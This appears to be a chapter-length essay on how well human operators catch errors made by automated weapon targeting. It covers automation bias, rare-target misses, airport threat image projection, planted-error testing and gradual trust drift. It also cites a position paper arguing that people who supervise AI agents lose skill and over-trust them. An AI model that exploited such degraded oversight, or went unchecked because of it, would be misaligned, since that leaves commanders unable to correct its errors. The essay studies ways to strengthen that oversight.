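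Some of these experiments tracked people's eyes. In a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Merritt and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. These results make it less likely that the operators who missed failures were unlucky in when they looked. But they don't establish that those operators looked too little, since that requires a standard for how much is enough. Two attempts to solve the problem by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen failed, which suggests that people can have a display in front of them without attending to it.

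In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) proposed a standard for monitoring, using a model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation. They applied it to data from earlier experiments. In the model, the best strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. People whose automation had constant, high reliability fell short of that strategy, which fits the complacency account. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made it worse. They may instead have been learning an unfamiliar job. The best strategy also depends on the penalties chosen for the model, and there is no agreement on how heavily to penalize a wrong strike.

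### Checking everything and still missing the error

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, set the standard more clearly by designing a task in which they could list exactly which readings a person needed in order to verify each of the machine's outputs.

The participants were 56 engineering students who supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke, and the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. At the same time, they had to log carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. An automated aid diagnosed the faults for 42 of the students, and the other 14 worked without help. The experimenters told the students with an aid beforehand that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

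The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over about two hours, and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students (43%) accepted. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. So the students were capable of diagnosing the fault, and many got it wrong because of the aid.

Moray and Inagaki would want to know whether those 18 students had checked enough, and most had. Eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and the other seven had skipped at least one. While the aid was working properly, the students as a whole opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings. Over time, they dropped only readings that they didn't strictly need.

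When the readings contradicted the aid, students who caught the error spent more time on each reading. Students who missed it kept to their usual pace, but a log of their mouse clicks would have made those eleven look like careful operators. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people look at contradictory information without taking it in, while others notice the contradiction and discount it.

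Earlier experiments on the same task had different results. Between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not verified it. One explanation probably doesn't cover all of these cases. Some people don't check, others check but miss the error, and the proportions seem to vary a lot between experiments.

The aid still improved overall accuracy. Students who used it diagnosed nearly all of the 18 ordinary faults correctly, while those without it diagnosed about 91% correctly. Over all 19 faults, that is roughly 18.6 correct diagnoses with the aid and 17.3 without. These results support adopting the aid, but not relying on its operators to catch its mistakes.

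The optimal-sampling objection can clear an operator of blame, and it gives designers a reason to fix the workload rather than admonish the crew. It matters less for interpreting a veto count, because the catch rate is the same whether the operator was lazy or overloaded. An operator who samples optimally but has time to check only one picture in ten still approves the other nine without checking them.

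### Rare targets

People also miss rare targets when searching for them is their only task. The rarer the targets are, the larger the share people miss, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants looked for tools among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When one display in ten contained a tool, they missed 16%, and when one in a hundred did, they missed 30%. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

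The example swarm has an error base rate of one in a hundred. If its operator missed 30% of the errors, the veto rate would be at least 0.7%. A crew with the same machine and a veto rate of 0.1% can't have caught more than 10% of the machine's errors. An effect as large as the one Wolfe found therefore can't explain the lowest veto rates alone. Either the machine makes errors less than 1% of the time, or something else also keeps the crew from catching them, such as poor pictures or too little time.

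Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. In 2007, Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with simulated X-rays of luggage. When weapons were rare, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. This pattern suggests that people didn't lose sensitivity but adopted a stricter criterion, meaning they wanted more evidence before reporting a weapon. The formula for the ideal criterion shows that a rational operator would also become stricter as errors became rarer. So some of the prevalence effect may be a reasonable response to the odds by people who gave too little thought to the consequences of a miss.

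Stephen Mitroff and Mathias Fleck offered a more mundane explanation in the same year. People who press "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row get into the habit of pressing it, and sometimes do so just as they notice the target. Participants caught many of these mistakes when Fleck and Mitroff let them correct their last answer. Wolfe's group replied in 2009 that people often missed rare targets in the harder luggage images even when they could correct themselves.

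A 2015 study by Michael Hout, Wolfe and colleagues suggests that people can miss rare targets because of a failure of perception. The researchers kept the overall number of targets high, so that nobody got into the habit of answering no, but made one type of target rare. Participants who looked directly at a rare target failed to report it in 12% to 34% of trials. The result is similar to that of the spacecraft study, where students opened the right readings but then accepted the wrong diagnosis.

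What a commander can do about it depends on the cause. If only the criterion has moved, it should be possible to move it back. Several methods that Wolfe's group tried in 2007 failed, but a short burst of retraining worked. During the retraining, weapons were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. If people instead stop recognising a tractor because they have seen nothing but tanks, telling them to be more careful probably won't help much.

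### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

None of these participants were deciding whether something was an enemy. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an online experiment that came closer to that decision. Its participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

Participants saw a partly obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation from an adviser, which the experimenters described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still going through that process. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer. They did this ten times, with no advice in some rounds.

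Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much people knew about AI and how much they had used it. It was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as an example of a little knowledge making people overconfident, in this case in the machine.

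The switching rate has the same weakness as the veto rate because it counts people who gave up a right answer together with people who corrected a wrong one. Participants also did little better than chance in five practice rounds without time pressure, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would average 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to stick with a first guess, so much of this switching may have been sensible.

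In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To see who followed bad advice, they used only the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
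|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a human or an AI | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

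The switching figures come from the paper's summary tables. The paper's text gives lower figures, 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, but cadets switched much less often than civilians in both sets of figures.

Encouragingly, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to make a mistake because of wrong advice. They were also much better at recognising aircraft, but the difference in mistakes remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, attitudes to it, age and sex. They suspect that military training is responsible but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the public had learned a lot about AI in between.

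The 8.3% and 18.2% figures probably understate how persuasive the AI was. Some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI, so they had nothing to change. The share who switched to the AI's answer must have been higher among those who started with the right answer and whom the AI then contradicted.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting it about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes participants who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. If so, the near-identical figures don't show that cadets and civilians were equally reluctant to accept correct advice.

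Cadets didn't much care whether the advice came from an AI or a human, but they switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% versus 4.6%). This information made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behaviour as a sign of good calibration, and in general it is. But any weapon that reaches a unit will come with the assurance that it has passed its tests. The cadets' response suggests that officers will defer to it more for that reason, including in situations where the tests no longer apply.

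### Advice and vetoes have different defaults

The civilians and cadets received advice rather than holding a veto, which affects how far their results apply to a swarm. Participants who did nothing kept their own first answer, whereas a swarm operator who does nothing lets the machine's answer stand. Most participants kept their first answer in most rounds. If people in general are slow to change a default, that habit protected the participants from bad advice but would make an operator more likely to accept a machine's bad answer.

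Like the people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which a swarm operator never has to do.

Only one of these experiments, by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), gave people something like a veto. Manzey and colleagues report that it used a version of the spacecraft task in which one aid recommended repairs and another carried them out by itself unless the operator vetoed them. Contrary to what Sharkey's argument predicts, operators with the veto spent more time cross-checking the diagnoses and coped better when the automation later broke down completely.

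This comparison does not establish that a veto makes people more careful. The aid with the veto allowed a fixed interval for objecting, so the two groups were under different time pressure, and Manzey and colleagues also mention strong practice effects. In their own experiment, the most automated aid needed the operator's consent before it acted. Its users took about 21 seconds to approve a repair, compared with 28 seconds for users of the less automated aids, and they skipped more checks on the most complicated faults. Yet they accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often than the others did. On this evidence, the time available may matter more than whether the operator has to approve an action or can only veto it.

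### What laboratories can't reproduce

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. The engineering students earned €70 each, and the cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of the points in a course. With lives at risk, operators might check more carefully, but they might also be slower to object if a false veto could leave their own side exposed to an attack. These experiments can't show which effect is larger because mistakes in them had no serious consequences.

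The sessions were also short. The cadets finished the whole survey in a median of 12 minutes. The students in the spacecraft study worked five 40-minute blocks, which is long for a laboratory but less than half of an ordinary shift. Bailey and Scerbo brought participants back for repeated sessions in a 2007 study, but these still fell far short of months of duty with the same machine.

The difference in training between experimental participants and weapon crews is a less serious gap than one might expect. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies that found complacency in experts as well as novices, and Wolfe's group found the prevalence effect in newly trained airport screeners. The cadets did better than civilians, but they were future officers at a university, not a weapon crew. A crew that has trained together might catch more errors because its members check one another, or fewer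 because each assumes that someone else has looked.

Realistic error rates are the hardest thing to reproduce in the laboratory. The flight simulator's routine missed at least one malfunction in eight, the spacecraft's aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, and the advice about aircraft was wrong about half the time. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that pattern continues at the error rates of a good weapon, laboratory catch rates overstate how often supervisors would catch its errors.

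Experimenters can't easily measure how often one person catches a reliable machine's errors, because the errors are so rare. If a machine is wrong once in a thousand announcements and each announcement takes ten seconds, an experimenter would need about 28 hours of a participant's time to see how that person handles ten errors. Experimenters usually give each person one error instead and count how many people catch it, but the result is imprecise. When 18 of 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, for example, the true share for people like them could be anywhere from about 29% to 58%. Experimenters also can't use the result to tell whether a particular operator would catch the next error.

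## Testing operators with planted errors

When a machine's real mistakes are too rare to study, testers can plant errors. They put a case they know is wrong into an operator's ordinary work, without saying which one it is, and see whether the operator catches it. This lets testers count catches as they would in a laboratory, but with trained people doing their real jobs for months or years.

The method comes from the military. SAGE, an American Cold War air defence network, used it to keep radar operators alert. But most of the evidence on how well it works comes from airports.

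### How airports plant threats in luggage

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a real bomb. Threat image projection, or TIP, adds images of weapons to some of these X-rays. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Most of the details below come from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), a study of a European airport.

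1. **Library.** The airport keeps a stock of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. This airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, roughly 600 of them bombs. Each item appeared in four images, from different angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.
2. **Insertion.** As a passenger's bag goes through the machine, software picks an image at random and merges it into the X-ray of the bag at a random position. Airports generally do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
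3. **Response.** A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
4. **Feedback.** The screener learns immediately whether the item was a planted one. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without it, in case the bag also holds a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who misses a planted item sees a message about it after a set time, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe.
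5. **Scoring.** The system records a hit or a miss. European Union rules prescribe extra training for anyone whose catch rate falls below a threshold.

For airport screeners, as for swarm operators, the right response is nearly always to let what is on the screen go ahead. But the X-ray machines in this study did not detect explosives automatically, so the screeners searched for threats without help, whereas a swarm operator checks a machine's conclusion. The airport data therefore show how well planted errors work as a test but provide little evidence about automation bias.

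### Over a million planted images at one airport

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw between July 2015 and June 2019. Planted threats appeared in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew the airport was monitoring them this way.

Buser and colleagues first checked whether the scores were reliable. Some planted images are much easier than others, so one screener may beat another by luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. To estimate it, they split each screener's images into two matched halves and measured how closely the two hit rates agreed across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times with different random splits.

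Longer tests are more reliable, and the results closely followed a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to about 0.82. The usual advice is that 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but that decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need at least 0.8.

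| Planted images needed per screener | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Last half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average over four years | 125 | 214 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues recommend about 100 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, provided the average hit rate stays below 90%. The number of images needed doubled over the four years because hit rates rose towards the maximum, which left less difference between good and bad screeners to measure. By the last half-year, more than half of the screeners had seen too few images to reach 0.7, and nobody had seen the 728 needed for 0.9.

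The hit rates may have risen because the screeners improved or because they learned to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations with their data. A rising score on planted errors can therefore be read in two ways, much like a low veto rate.

Reliability also describes only how well a test ranks operators, not how many errors they catch. If every operator caught exactly 95% of errors, the reliability would be zero, even though a commander would have good reason to be satisfied with their performance.

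The second question was whether people who find planted images also find real objects. The airport regularly ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. In 1,184 of these tests with items hidden in bags, screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Earlier evidence was weaker. A 2017 study by Stephen Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

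Detection seems to have depended more on how well the testers had hidden the item than on who was looking. In Buser and colleagues' statistical model, an average screener had about an 82% chance of finding a gun in the easiest grade of covert test and a 35% chance in the hardest, other things being equal. A catch rate therefore depends on both the operator and the planted errors, so anyone who quotes one should also say how hard the errors were to catch.

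Screeners scored higher on planted images than on covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who finds 90% of planted images will find 90% of real threats. A crew that scored 90% on planted images and 79% on covert tests would miss 21% of threats, about twice the 10% implied by its planted-image score.

### The 2015 covert tests in the United States

Covert tests of American airport checkpoints went far worse. Screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, according to Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) in the ABC News report *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*. In one test, a screener patted down a man who had set off an alarm but missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The official results are secret, but government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. Roth (2015),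 the inspector general whose office ran the tests, told a Senate subcommittee in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across eight airports.

These screeners weren't necessarily so much worse than the Europeans. Buser and colleagues looked only at items in X-rayed bags, while the American audit covered body scanners, according to its public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015). Software in these scanners marks anything unusual with a box on an outline of a body, and a screener then investigates. If the software misses an object, the screener may have nothing to investigate. Roth blamed the technology and the procedures as well as human error, so the 4% success rate measures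 the performance of the whole checkpoint.

A covert test of a swarm would likewise measure how many errors get past the software, the screen and the operator combined, which is the figure a commander should care about most. Planted images are more useful for measuring how much of the problem lies with the operator.

Officials raised two objections to such covert tests. In 2013 John Pistole, who then ran the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), described the agency's testers as "super terrorists" who knew its procedures and could exploit them. That may have been fair for some tests, but Roth's testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. In 2015 Pistole's successor, Neffenger, pointed out that the inspector general had tested only one part of the agency's defences. The agency does also rely on intelligence and other measures, but that doesn't make the checkpoints any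 better. They did badly again in 2017, when a source quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* (2017) put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a swarm's operators catch 18 of 20 planted errors. Their estimated catch rate is 90%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68%, they would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more, and if it were 99%, they would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or fewer. The result is therefore consistent with operators missing anywhere from almost none of the errors to about a third of them.

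The example swarm announces 1,000 engagements a month. If testers add 20 planted errors a month, about 2% of what the operators see, the interval narrows slowly:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% | 1 month |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% | 2.5 months |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% | 5 months |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% | 20 months |

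Small tests are much better at exposing a bad crew than at certifying a good one. Operators who caught 1 planted error in 20 would have a catch rate of at most about 25%, which is low enough to show a problem without more tests. If the reported American figures are right, 70 tests were enough to put the checkpoints' success rate between about 1% and 12%.

Testers could get a larger sample by pooling crews, but an average can hide a crew that needs help. If nine crews catch 95% of planted errors and a tenth catches 20%, the average is 87.5%. The intervals also assume that the planted errors are independent, so testers should vary them.

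### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors went through, which can't be determined from the log. Harlan Mills of IBM worked out a way to do this for computer programs in 1972. One member of a team puts known faults into a program, and the others look for faults of any kind. *Software Quality* explains that Mills's method assumes the others find the same share of the real faults as of the planted ones.

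Say operators catch 40 of 50 planted errors and also veto 8 engagements that later turn out to be real errors. They caught 80% of the planted errors, so the 8 real ones should be about 80% of the total:

estimated real errors = real errors caught / catch rate on planted errors = 8 / 0.8 = 10

On this estimate, two wrong attacks went ahead. The estimate required checking that the eight vetoes were right, but not visiting any wrecks.

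The estimate depends mostly on this assumption. Cameron's (2013) teaching notes on software testing, *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, state that the results apply to real faults only if the planted ones are representative of them. If operators catch real errors only half as often as planted ones, their catch rate on real errors is 40%, and the estimate becomes 8 / 0.4 = 20. Twelve wrong attacks would then have gone ahead instead of two, with no difference in the test results.

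Chance also adds uncertainty, but less. Even if the 80% figure were exactly right for real errors, catching 8 would be reasonably compatible with a true total of 8 to 14. Planting more errors would do little to reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of real errors.

Even so, knowing the catch rate makes the veto rate more informative. If operators veto 0.5% of the machine's decisions and catch 80% of its real errors, its error rate can't be much above 0.6%.

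### Which wrong targets to plant

An engagement can be wrong for several reasons, and each leaves different evidence on the operator's screen. A set of planted errors for the swarm might include these four kinds:

| Kind | Planted announcement | What should give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | A truck of a model that both armies use, labelled as an enemy vehicle | The map of friendly units |
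| Civilian | A tractor towing a hay trailer, labelled "armoured vehicle" | The picture |
| Decoy | An inflatable tank | No engine heat and no tracks in the mud |
| Outdated data | A real tank whose crew surrendered half an hour ago | The time on the picture and a later radio report |

Testers should write down in advance what would reveal each error, as Manzey and colleagues did for the faults in their simulated spacecraft. A colleague with unlimited time could then try each case using only the operator's screen. If the colleague can't find the error either, the case shouldn't count against the operator. The case is still worth keeping because it identifies a kind of mistake that no operator could stop with the current equipment.

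Catch rates need to be calculated separately for each kind of error. Suppose the 50 planted errors in the previous example were 40 tractors and 10 friendly trucks, and the operators caught 38 tractors but only 2 trucks. Their overall catch rate is still 80%. But if all 8 of the real errors they caught involved friendly trucks, the relevant catch rate is 20%, and the estimated total is 40 real errors rather than 10.

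The best material for these tests is probably footage from earlier missions, especially cases where the software made a mistake. But using only those cases would leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

The airports' rate of 1% to 4% is a sensible starting point for planting errors, with the moments chosen at random. If a machine has a 1% error rate, planting at 2% would mean that about two in three of the errors an operator sees are fake. Planting errors much more often would take up time the operator needs for real targets. In a quiet unit whose swarm announces 30 engagements a month, planting at 2% would produce a test only every seven or eight weeks, and it would take years to learn anything about the crew. Such a unit would have to do most of its testing on a simulator.

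### Planting correct targets too

An operator who vetoed everything would catch every planted error, so testers need to measure false vetoes as well. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate the equivalent false-alarm rate in the airport study because the system counted rejected bags only in total, and screeners had rejected many of them for reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid.

Some airports use a version of TIP that displays a complete, pre-recorded image of a bag instead of adding a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. These systems can also show harmless bags, which lets airports count false alarms. Testers of a swarm could likewise plant announcements of genuine enemy tanks and count how often operators veto them.

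Ordinary tanks would be of little use for measuring how often operators veto correct targets. The log already shows that they rarely veto ordinary ones, and measuring a false-veto rate of around 0.05% would take many thousands of planted cases. Testers should pick correct targets that look wrong, such as a tank under camouflage netting or one towing a trailer. Say two operators each see 50 planted errors and 50 of these difficult tanks, and both catch 45 of the errors. One also vetoes 5 of the tanks, while the other vetoes 40. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the first has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.6 and the second about 0.4. The second operator can barely tell the errors from the difficult tanks, and catches most of the errors only by vetoing most targets.

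Those assumptions may need adjusting. In the doctoral dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) reports that several studies cast doubt on d′ as a measure for X-ray screening, because images with threats vary more than images without them. A related measure that allows for this difference seems to work better. Data from planted cases could settle whether the same is true of drone images.

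Including correct recordings keeps operators from passing the test just by recognising a replay. If every replay contained an error, an operator who noticed that the shadows didn't match the time of day could veto it without looking at the vehicle. Correct recordings also let an armed force count false vetoes. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on planted threats, and a force that did this without counting false vetoes would reward operators for vetoing even correct targets.

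### Keeping a planted target from being attacked

If a screener misses a planted image of a gun, no harm follows, because the gun doesn't exist. A swarm attacks unless its operator objects, so the test must prevent it from attacking any planted target the operator misses.

The simplest protection is to create planted announcements only at the operator's end. Drones send their announcements to the control station as usual, and test software there adds its own to the screen. No drone receives the planted target, so none attacks it when the countdown ends. As a second, separate safeguard, each drone should attack only targets it has detected with its own sensors and reject anything carrying a test code. Testers should also use old recordings and never put a false label on a vehicle that is in front of an armed drone. If it is unclear whether an announcement is real, the system should cancel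 the attack.

A planted target can do damage in other ways. An operator who sees the swarm about to hit a friendly truck might call off every attack in progress or warn a convoy that isn't there. Telling the operator immediately that the target was planted limits this harm, and anyone else who saw the announcement should be told too. The test also takes up the operator's attention while the countdowns on real targets continue. The system could pause those countdowns during a test and then restart them, much as an airport screener gets a second look at the bag. But pausing makes the work easier than usual. Where real attacks can't wait, it is better to delay the test until no other countdown is running, though then nobody measures how operators perform when they are busiest.

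Test data can cause a false alarm if they reach a live system, as the US military learned on 9 November 1979, when screens at the headquarters of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, attributes the alarm to test data that entered the live warning computers by accident. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, describes attack-simulation software that was testing the computers when its output inexplicably moved to the regular display. It disputes the popular story that somebody loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

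NORAD's staff couldn't tell at first that the attack was fake. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), written by a White House military aide, relays the defence secretary's account of what happened next. Within about a minute, officers at several command centres noticed that the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. They dismissed the threat in under six minutes.

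This accidental error in effect tested people as a planted one would, and they caught it. But they had separate sensors to consult, and nuclear forces wouldn't attack merely because nobody objected. A swarm operator with a few seconds and one picture from the attacking drone would have neither advantage.

NORAD afterwards built a separate test facility for $16 million, and the Pentagon banned connecting the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. More false alarms followed in June 1980. NORAD had been checking its communication lines with messages formatted like real attack warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty component replaced some of the zeros with other digits. NORAD then changed the format of its test messages.

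Both remedies make sense, but they make planted errors hard to disguise. Operators at a separate facility know that nothing is real, and a test message in a special format is easy to spot. Each planted announcement could instead carry a code that the drones, other command posts and intelligence databases all recognise and reject, while the operator's screen shows nothing unusual. This seems feasible, but it depends on every connected system checking the code, and armed forces connect new systems all the time.

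### Recognisable tests and heightened vigilance

Operators may learn to spot the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and the screeners judged that 34% of them had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene. A gun might appear to pierce the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. People who look for such flaws can score well without being good at finding weapons.

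The effect on the scores is limited. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted images overall. If they had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82% of the rest. More realistic images would also help. The problem affected 65% of images in which the software had placed a weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it had placed one in a bag. For a swarm, changing the label on genuine footage should leave fewer clues than pasting a tractor into a scene.

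Colleagues can also warn operators about a test. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that screeners at the airport in Jackson, Mississippi, had received details of upcoming covert tests, including the testers' race and gender. A crew that lives together on a small base would be at least as likely to share such details.

Testing almost certainly makes operators more alert than they would otherwise be. Airports use TIP partly for that purpose, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. This is not a problem for a force that tests its operators permanently, because the heightened alertness is then normal, but it is a serious problem for a temporary audit. A crew that catches 90% of errors during a month of tests may catch far fewer once the testers leave, and the 90% figure would then overstate its performance. Testers could measure the effect by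 planting errors at a rate of 0.5% in some units and 4% in others and comparing the catch rates. They should also compare false vetoes, because operators who expect more errors will probably stop more correct attacks.

Constant testing may also make people less alert to real threats. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted item. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects so that screeners keep expecting real threats. A swarm operator might similarly veto a real error, assume it was a test, and never report that the software had started to fail. The feedback should make clear when a vetoed target was not a test.

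Covert tests with real objects are harder to run with a drone swarm than at an airport. Testers can't send a real tractor down a road under armed drones. They could fly drones with inert warheads over a training range and let operators believe the warheads are live, but the operators would know it was a range. Planted recordings may be as close as anyone can safely get to testing operators in a war zone.

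### Failures nobody thought to plant

Testers can only plant errors they can imagine. Before the Maven system reached Ukraine, test cases based on its work in Afghanistan would presumably have contained the kinds of mistakes it made there. Operators could have scored 95% on those cases and still had no idea what a mistake would look like in a Ukrainian winter. Mills's estimate would also fail, because the real errors would no longer resemble the planted ones.

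Testers can partly address this by adding each newly discovered kind of error to the library and having people who didn't build the system invent others. They could also score the first appearance of each new kind separately. Operators seeing a kind of decoy for the first time are in roughly the same position as when they face an unforeseen failure, but by the tenth they know what to look for. First appearances are few, so their catch rate would be imprecise, but it would be a fairer guide to how operators handle surprises than their average score.

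The other safeguard is to keep checking a random sample of executed strikes. The sample can reveal errors of any kind, including ones that neither the testers nor the operators thought of. If it contains many more errors than the testers expected from the planted cases, the library is out of date.

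## How checking changes over long deployments

Operators who check carefully in their first week with a swarm may check less after six months. Trust drift is a gradual change in how much an operator relies on a system over weeks or months of use. People who keep finding mistakes come to rely on a machine less, but when a machine rarely errs, reliance probably mostly increases.

Tiredness and loss of skill can also lower a catch rate. Tiredness sets in within a shift and goes away with rest. An operator who has lost skill may still open every picture but recognise tractors less reliably than before, and neither rest nor a reminder to be careful will help much.

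A unit can use planted errors, such as a mislabelled tractor, to distinguish between tiredness, loss of skill and growing reliance on the machine. If testers plant the errors only in the first minutes of a shift, in January and again in December, tiredness has little effect on the comparison. Operators who miss an error in December can then look at the same picture without the machine's label and with no time limit. If they recognise the tractor at once, they still have the skill but have come to rely more on the machine.

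Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) both trust the agents too much and lose their own skills, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and the strength of its case depends on the long-run studies.

### How uneventful engagements reduce checking

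Suppose a new operator expects about 5% of announcements to be wrong, and is about as sure of this as someone who has seen one error in 20. Over the next 1,000 announcements, the operator notices no errors. The obvious update lowers the estimate to one error in 1,020, or about 0.1%.

That update is valid only if the operator would have noticed every error. Suppose the operator opened one picture in ten and recognised 30% of the errors in those pictures. The 1,000 announcements then provide about as much information as 30 perfectly checked ones, and the estimate should be one error in 50, or 2%. If the true rate was 1%, the announcements contained ten errors, and the operator had a 74% chance of noticing none of them.

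Checking also takes attention that the operator may need for another drone. At an error rate of 2%, about one check in 170 would stop a wrong strike. At 0.1%, about one in 3,400 would, and few busy people would keep checking for so few errors. So the operator checks less, finds even fewer errors and becomes more confident.

This process continues unless the operator hears about the errors. Airport screeners are told when they miss a planted gun, but a swarm operator who lets a real error through usually doesn't find out. Operators don't explicitly weigh the time saved by skipping a check against the harm it might cause, but the time saved is obvious to them and the harm is mostly invisible.

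### Repeated sessions and a month of driving

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) is the laboratory study that comes closest to testing how checking changes over long deployments. In two experiments, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. One experiment ran over three sessions and tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure. Monitoring got worse as participants gained experience with the system. More reliable automation also produced more trust and poorer monitoring.

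The work began as a doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), which reports that participants with more trust and confidence in the automation monitored it less well overall. Trust may have caused the poor monitoring, or poor monitoring may have caused the trust, since a person who misses a machine's failures sees it as reliable. Performance was also worse on the more demanding displays, and it kept falling there too as participants gained experience. An armed force that gives each operator more drones as the crew becomes more experienced would combine high demands with long experience, two of the conditions that harmed monitoring most.

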